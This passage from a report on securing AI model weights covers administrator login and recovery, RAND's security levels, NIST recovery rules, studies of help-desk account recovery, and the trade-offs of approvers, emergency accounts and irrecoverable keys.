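Most of the remote attacks described so far would fail before login, because the network has no outside connection and staff can reach it only from hardened rooms with a multi-factor check at the door. An attacker with an administrator's password and security key would still have to enter one of those rooms in person. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. No wireless devices are allowed in the rooms, so nobody could receive a texted code there.

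That makes the choice of staff much more important. The draft sorts every position into one of five sensitivity levels, with checks repeated every 18 months at the lowest and every 13 months at the highest. RAND's Level 3 includes extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights, so the draft repeats checks less often even though it is for a higher level. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can withstand a capable state and raise the possibility of government help. They haven't settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how far a company can monitor employees in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

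Thiergart and colleagues also leave open who should check compliance. In this version, a company's own chief security officer or site manager can certify its secure facilities. They ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. It seems inadequate for a standard meant to protect against the most capable states.

### Developers' promises and government rules

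Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework in 2023 that ties safety requirements to a model's capabilities and risks. RAND wrote in 2024 that the security part of such frameworks often specified the attackers a model should be safe from, but did not yet give concrete plans for security measures. That description is now two years old, and it doesn't cover later versions of the frameworks or the protections the companies had in place at the time.

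A developer that promises to resist a class of attacker is free to choose its methods, but outsiders learn little from the promise about how its administrators log in. They can use RAND's levels to infer roughly which measures to expect. If a developer claims to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, then based on RAND's Level 3, outsiders would expect hardware keys, two approvers for changes to sensitive code, and no persistent access to weights. A developer that does something else may still be secure, but it should be able to explain what replaces each missing measure.

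The wording of a commitment can leave its scope unclear. "We use multi-party authorization for model weights" could refer to reading the weights, copying them, or changing the code that protects them. It might cover the production servers but not the researchers' environment, or full-time employees but not contractors.

Outside testing could answer some of these questions. At Level 2, RAND requires a review and penetration test by an accredited outside organisation. At Level 3, it calls for an elite team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and employee credentials to act as an insider. The team should pay special attention to the authentication system. A developer could publish the date and scope of such a test, and how many of the problems it has fixed, without showing attackers how to break in. A certificate that it has security policies would be much weaker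 evidence.

The UK's voluntary AI security code sets baseline provisions and is the intended basis for a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body. Sotiropoulos explains how to apply the code in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the government commissioned and officials reviewed at each version. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists identity, authentication and access control as necessary in all four phases of an AI system's life, from design to operation. A company that tightened logins only when a model was ready for customers would leave the weights exposed during training.

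Government contracts can make security guidance mandatory. RAND's Level 3 includes the measures in NIST's SP 800-171, which sets requirements for contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified government information. An AI developer with such a contract may have to meet those requirements on the systems that hold the information, but its weights could be on other systems that the contract doesn't cover.

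The table compares the main requirements. The row for developers reflects only RAND's description from 2024.

| Source | Login for people near the weights | Limits on privileged access | How it was reached | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Level 1 | Password with texted code or app | Access by role, with a log | Interviews, literature, workshops | Nobody |
| RAND, Level 2 | FIDO or hardware key, repeated for each action or after about a minute | Relevant staff only | As above | Nobody |
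| RAND, Level 3 | As Level 2 | Two approvers for sensitive code, no persistent access, caps of 100, 50 and 20 | As above, with some dispute | Nobody |
| RAND, Levels 4 and 5 | Adds passwords and keys with at least 128 bits of randomness | 24-hour delay on code changes, supervised entry at Level 5 | As above, with deep dispute | Nobody |
| NIST | One factor, two factors or phishing-resistant login, by assurance level | Not covered | Public drafts and comments | Federal agencies |
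| Thiergart and colleagues | Left to existing baselines | Two people for critical operations and in secure rooms | Workshops and working groups | Nobody yet |
| Developers' frameworks, 2024 | No concrete plan | No concrete plan | Company policy | The company, by its own promise |

### Do detailed lists make anyone safer?

A company can complete every item on a security checklist and still leave an attacker a way in. RAND acknowledges that an overly prescriptive framework may distract an organisation from its particular needs. In recent years, general security frameworks have increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements.

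Experience partly supports the objection. The US rule on biographical facts covered call records, but two phone companies accepted such facts before moving a customer's number, arguably a more dangerous step. Even an agent who exactly followed the help-desk procedure in the Clorox lawsuit could have reset a password for a prepared impostor. RAND's password rules, which NIST prohibits, show how a list can preserve a practice after specialists have rejected it.

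RAND replies that flexibility works best when a company bears most of its own losses. Stolen weights could harm people who had no say in the company's security decisions, so one security team's unusual view of the risks would affect everyone. Without shared benchmarks, two developers could both claim strong security and mean different things. The Snowflake thefts support RAND's argument, because customers set their own login rules and even a crude second-factor requirement would have prevented most of the thieves' logins.

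RAND also says that its benchmarks are not a compliance regime and should inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. That is a weaker defence, because RAND can't control how other people use its levels. Within two years, a task force was drafting a standard for one of the levels. Insurers, customers and regulators want simple answers, and asking which level a company meets is an easy way to get one.

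RAND's list includes attempts to break the system. The outside team at Level 3 starts with employee credentials and looks for a way to the weights, so a company can't pass merely by producing documents. RAND also warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for a weakness elsewhere, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. Serious testing begins only at the higher levels, though, and a company under pressure to comply cheaply would probably stop at Level 1 or 2.

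Login rules work better as checklist items than many other security measures do, provided that they describe the result. A company can meet a rule that administrators must have security keys just by buying the keys. If the rule is that no administrator account opens without a security key, a tester can show that the company has broken it by finding one other way in, including through the help desk. RAND's Level 2 also asks management to promote a security mindset, which is much harder to test.

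To check a cap on how many people can copy the weights, an auditor would have to count everyone who can use or reset each account with that right. For example, a laboratory limited to 20 people could also give the right to a service account that 200 people can use, and its access list would show only 20 names and one program.

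## Replacing a lost administrator credential

An attacker can try an account's recovery procedure whether or not the administrator has lost a credential. Recovery therefore has to withstand the same attackers as login, even though the real administrator then has fewer ways to prove their identity.

### Adding up the ways in

Suppose an attacker can defeat an account's login with probability a and its recovery procedure with probability b, independently, and tries both. He gets in with probability

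1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab

If an attacker has a 0.001 chance of defeating login and a 0.1 chance of defeating recovery (both figures are invented), the chance of getting in through at least one of them is about 0.101. A perfect login would lower this only to 0.1, while a recovery procedure ten times harder to defeat would lower it to about 0.011.

Every extra recovery method that is sufficient by itself makes the account less secure. With three such methods, each of which an attacker can defeat with probability 0.1, he gets in with probability 1 − 0.999 × 0.9³, or about 0.27. If the company requires two methods together, he defeats both with probability 0.01, provided that defeating each takes a different resource. A texted code and a phone call to the same number don't meet this condition, because an attacker who controls the number can defeat both.

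### Audits of lost second factors

Amft and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 websites. The most common recovery methods were contacting the site's support staff (38%) and using backup codes (35%). A quarter of the sites published no recovery information. Users could log in with hardware keys at 179 sites, but none of these listed a hardware key as a recovery method, though some advised users to register several. The researchers then pretended to lose the second factor for their test accounts and got back into about half of them.

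The researchers ran the practical test on 71 sites, including 28 of the highest-ranked, 27 chosen at random and 16 chosen by hand. They opened free accounts, waited a week and then tried to log in without the second factor or any backup codes. If a site had no automatic recovery, they told its support staff that they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They had access to the account's email inbox throughout.

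The researchers regained 37 of the 71 accounts and lost 30, and four sites never answered. Control of the inbox was enough to regain 26 of the 37. Four sites removed the second factor immediately, without asking any questions. Ten accounts reopened after they supplied facts such as the organisation's name, the date they had created the account or where they usually logged in. An intruder could find many of these facts in public sources or in the inbox.

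Backup codes made less difference than they should have. Even a long random code does not protect an account if support staff will accept a plausible email instead. The researchers had set up backup codes on 39 accounts and regained access to 22 of them without using the codes.

Two sites tried to get a second person's approval by asking the account's owner to authorise the reset. They assumed the account belonged to a team, but the owner was the person asking, so the researchers approved their own request. Amft and colleagues point out that this could leave administrators less protected than ordinary users, whose requests go to somebody else. A company needs to name in advance who approves resets for its top administrators.

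Three sites imposed a wait of 3 to 14 days and sent repeated warnings, but only to the inbox, where an intruder could delete them.

The sites' written policies did not reliably predict how they handled account recovery. Nine sites reopened accounts after warning that they would not, and none of the 71 followed its own recovery documentation exactly. A laboratory that wants to know how its help desk handles a lost key should test the help desk as well as read the manual.

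The 52% success rate probably doesn't carry over to administrators. The accounts were new and almost empty, which some support staff gave as a reason to be lenient and others as a reason to refuse. The researchers also failed to recover 13 accounts because they refused to send identity documents, though someone with a good forgery might have succeeded. The test excluded services that required a contract, which would rule out most of the systems a laboratory depends on. In a similar study that Amft and colleagues cite, Gerlitz and colleagues also recovered about half of their accounts and found no agreed best practice.

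Among passkeys and authenticator apps, device-bound passkeys are the most serious to lose. In 2019 the FIDO Alliance advised registering several authenticators for each account. Blessing and colleagues consider that unrealistic for the general public, many of whom own only one suitable device or travel with only one. To restore synced passkeys on a new device, the user logs in to her Apple or Google account and then typically enters the code that unlocked an old device. An impostor who has both the account login and the code can restore all the passkeys stored in that account.

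Other fallbacks also bring back older weaknesses. Kunke and colleagues (2021) assessed 12 ways to recover accounts protected by FIDO2 and found that some, such as personal questions and backup passwords, undermined the purpose of logging in without a password. Gilsenan and colleagues (2023) examined 22 authenticator apps and found that most backups relied on weaker methods such as text messages or email. An employer can avoid these weaknesses by buying its administrators spare keys, as the FIDO Alliance originally advised.

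### NIST's recovery rules

NIST's 2025 guidelines recognise four kinds of recovery. A service must support at least one of them.

| Method | Main requirements | How long a code lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Saved code | At least 64 random bits, kept offline by the user | Until she uses or replaces it |
| Code sent by text message or voice call | At least six random digits | 10 minutes |
| Code sent by email | At least six random digits | 24 hours |
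| Code sent by post | At least six random digits | 21 days in the contiguous United States, 30 days elsewhere |
| Code sent to a recovery contact | As for the channel used, to a trusted person the user has named | Up to 24 hours longer than usual |
| Repeated identity proofing | The same level of checking as at enrolment | – |

The three rows for text, email and post all describe what NIST calls issued codes. The user must confirm a new recovery address by returning a code sent there, and the service should remind her every year to review her contacts. After she uses a saved code, the service must cancel it and give her another.

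To recover an account that uses two factors, the user must supply two recovery codes of different kinds, supply one code plus a single-factor authenticator that she still has, or go through identity proofing again. A texted code and an emailed code count as the same kind because both are issued codes.

The recovery rules for the highest assurance level are the same as for two-factor accounts, unless the company originally verified the person's identity at the highest level of identity proofing, in an attended on-site session. So an administrator who logs in with a security key that nobody can copy may be able to recover her account with her password and a texted code, both of which a fake login page can collect. If she did have the on-site session, the company must compare her face or another biometric with the one it recorded then.

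A company can meet NIST's minimum requirements without offering its administrators any recovery codes. It seems better to enroll them on site and repeat the in-person identity check after a loss, because most of them will come to an office anyway.

Every recovery must trigger a notice to the user or to somebody she has designated. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses for each account. If an administrator's phone was stolen along with her credential, a designated colleague may be the only one who sees the notice in time.

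NIST also says to treat a lost authenticator as stolen and disable it promptly. The user needs only one factor, such as a password, to report the loss. This lower standard makes sense because wrongly disabling a key causes inconvenience, while leaving a stolen one active may let someone in. RAND says reporting a lost device should be easy and free of blame, since an employee who expects a reprimand may spend a day looking for the device before reporting it.

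### A key lost abroad

Suppose a cluster operator is at a conference abroad when a thief takes the bag containing her security key, phone and passport. She still has her laptop. That evening a training run fails, and she wants to log back in to the cluster.

The table compares six ways to restore her access. The delays and costs are rough estimates, and the last column assumes an impostor who has researched her thoroughly.

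| Method | Delay | Cost | What the impostor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | Minutes | A few minutes of staff time | A file containing the answers |
| Texted code | Minutes with her phone, perhaps days without it | Almost nothing | Her phone or number, or a chance to trick her out of the code |
| Posted code | A week or more, and she must be there to collect it | Postage and lost work | Access to her post, or a changed address record |
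| Video call with an identity document | An hour to a day | About an hour of staff time | A convincing document and a matching face, real or faked |
| Spare key | Minutes if she carries it separately, a day or more if someone sends it | One extra key | The spare key and its PIN |
| Return in person, with two colleagues' approval | A day or more | Travel and lost work | Two colleagues who are deceived or complicit |

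The theft weakens several of these methods. The thief may be able to read a texted code on the stolen phone's locked screen, and a replacement SIM card can take days to reach someone abroad. A code sent by post goes to the administrator's home while they are away. On a video call, the administrator has no document to show, while the thief has the real passport but doesn't match its photo. Amft and colleagues warn that whatever causes the loss of a second factor can also destroy the means of recovery, and they cite work in which attackers defeated video identification with falsified documents.

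A help desk under pressure may be tempted by personal questions, which still work for her and for anyone else who has the answers.

The best option for an administrator who loses her key is a spare, provided it wasn't in the same bag. She needs at least three keys: one she uses, one that travels in separate luggage and one in a safe at the office. She can log in with the second and remove the first from her account, and nobody has to verify her identity.

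If an administrator loses both of her security keys while travelling, the company could use a video call to restore her access to email and calendar, but not her control of the cluster. She would regain full permissions only after she returned and two colleagues who know her approved a new key in person. Until then, another operator would have to restart any training run that stopped.

### What the help desk does

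Callers have talked help desks into resetting companies' most powerful accounts, so help-desk staff shouldn't be able to complete such a reset alone. A procedure for administrators might go as follows.

1. The help desk suspends the missing key and ends the administrator's open sessions. Light evidence is enough for this step.
2. It ends the call and contacts her, or her manager if she has no phone, using details that the company recorded before the request.
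3. Two approvers outside the help desk each meet her and confirm the reset with their own security keys. Neither may be the person who asked for it. A familiar voice on the phone isn't enough, because software can clone one.
4. The system notifies her, her designated colleague and the security team, through at least two channels.
5. She registers the new key, but it can't change permissions or reach weights for another 24 hours.

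Software has to enforce the third and fifth steps, because if staff can make exceptions, an impostor will invent a good reason for one.

An attacker could also use the first step to harass administrators by reporting all their keys missing on the same night. Suspending a key is therefore better than deleting it. NIST allows a service to reactivate a suspended authenticator after the user logs in with another valid one, so an administrator with a spare could undo a false report in minutes. Several reports in one night should also alert the security team, because the attacker may hope that a crisis will make the help desk less careful.

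### Two approvers and one help desk

Multi-party authorization should protect the weights even if an attacker takes over one administrator's account. Suppose a laboratory has 20 administrators, the most that RAND would allow to copy weights, and an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over each account, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker takes over at least one account is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, and the chance of taking over at least two is 6%.

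Requiring two approvers therefore makes the attacker's success between five and six times less likely. But suppose one help desk can reset all 20 accounts, and the attacker deceives it with probability h. If he succeeds, he can take as many accounts as he wants. The table adds this route to the ones above.

| Chance of deceiving the help desk | At least one account | At least two accounts | Gain from the second approver |
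|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 5.5 times |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.6 times |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.3 times |

At the bottom of the table, the second approver adds inconvenience for the staff and little protection for the weights.

Dividing the administrators into teams lowers the risk. Suppose the two approvers must come from different teams of ten. Without a help desk, the attacker gets an account in each team with probability (1 − 0.98¹⁰)², or about 0.033. If each team has its own recovery desk, which he can deceive with probability 0.1, the probability rises to about 0.07, less than half the 0.15 for a shared desk. This assumes that deceiving one desk doesn't help him deceive the other, which is probably false if both follow the same script.

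The laboratory can also require two approvals for the reset itself, as in the procedure above. That removes the help desk as a single point of failure, but anyone who gains control of two approvers can reset all the others' credentials. The 24-hour hold gives the remaining administrators a chance to notice the reset.

A smaller group of approvers is safer, but getting two approvals from it is harder. If each approver is unavailable with probability 0.1, a group of three will have fewer than two available about one time in 36, and a group of five about one time in 2,200. With the earlier hijacking probability of 0.02 per approver, an attacker hijacks at least two members of a group of five with probability 0.004, compared with 0.06 for a group of 20. A group of about five therefore seems a good size for approving resets, even at a laboratory with many more administrators.

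### Emergency accounts

Normal recovery may not work if the identity provider is down or a mistaken rule has locked out every administrator. An emergency account, also called a break-glass account, exists for these cases. It needs a login that doesn't depend on the identity provider, and the company usually exempts it from rules that could lock it out.

These same exemptions make the account attractive to an intruder. RAND also worried that break-glass access often opens sensitive material that nobody can easily reach any other way. That danger is easier to avoid, because an account meant for restoring logins doesn't need permission to decrypt weights, and a legal department can examine the records it needs without having every encryption key.

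A reasonable arrangement is to register two security keys to the emergency account, store them in separate safes and give their PINs to people who can't open the safes. Any use of the account should immediately alert several people, including some who have no power to use it. The company should also test the account a few times a year, because otherwise people tend to find out that it has stopped working only when they need it.

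Even a narrow emergency account can be dangerous if it can restore an administrator's login, because an intruder could use it to restore one for himself and then reach the weights. The hold on new keys should therefore also apply to logins restored this way. A company may want an exception for a real crisis, but each exception gives intruders another way in and should be included in the sum at the start.

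### Keys that nobody can replace

RAND's top security level includes an "irrecoverable key policy," which allows no alternative access and no retrieval system for any key that encrypts the weights or gives access to them. If the password or security key is lost, the data are lost for good. An impostor cannot persuade an employee to restore access, because no employee has the power to do so.

This policy sets b to zero in the first calculation, but it also means that a lost key, otherwise an inconvenience, could destroy a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. The company can reduce that risk by preparing several keys in advance, or by dividing the decryption secret so that a fixed number of holders must combine their shares to recover it. Suppose each holder loses a key or share with probability 0.05 and an attacker obtains it with probability 0.001, all independently.

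| What it takes to decrypt | Company loses the weights | Attacker can decrypt them |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Any one of three keys | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Any two of three shares | 0.007 | 0.000003 |
| Any two of five shares | 0.00003 | 0.00001 |

Spare keys alone protect against loss but give an attacker more targets. Requiring any two of five shares protects much better than a single key against both loss and compromise. The figures are invented and depend heavily on each share being lost or compromised independently. Five shares stored in the same building would survive a fire no better than one.

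RAND does not specify whether keys prepared in advance count as alternative access. But the policy clearly rules out issuing a new key after a loss, which is the step an impostor needs.

RAND considered only theft, so a model that nobody can ever open again counts as protected by its measure. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues for the same security level lists availability as an objective, alongside confidentiality and integrity. A laboratory that adopted the irrecoverable-key policy without preparing spares would protect confidentiality at the expense of availability.

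### Locked out during a training run

At RAND's top security level, staff may not break a security rule even while the system is down. For example, they may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to debug a critical fault. RAND therefore rejects the usual argument for quick recovery at this level, which is that an idle cluster is expensive. At lower levels, a laboratory has to weigh the expense of downtime against the security risk.

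Suppose a developer's administrators lose four keys a year, and one loss in ten coincides with a failure that only the locked-out person can fix. If careful recovery takes a day longer than quick recovery, and an idle day costs $1 million, careful recovery costs an extra $400,000 a year (4 × 0.1 × $1 million). If theft of the weights would cost $100 million, quick recovery is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the annual chance of theft.

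A help desk that accepts personal questions could easily add more than that. Including harm to anyone outside the company, which the $100 million leaves out, would lower the threshold further. A lockout usually ends when the administrator gets home, but the laboratory can't retrieve a stolen copy of the weights.

The one-in-ten figure is the most useful number to change. Training a second operator who can handle nine out of ten of those failures would cut the annual cost of careful recovery to $40,000 and the break-even point to 0.04 percentage points. It would also make it easier for a help-desk worker to refuse an urgent caller, because somebody else could restart the run that night.
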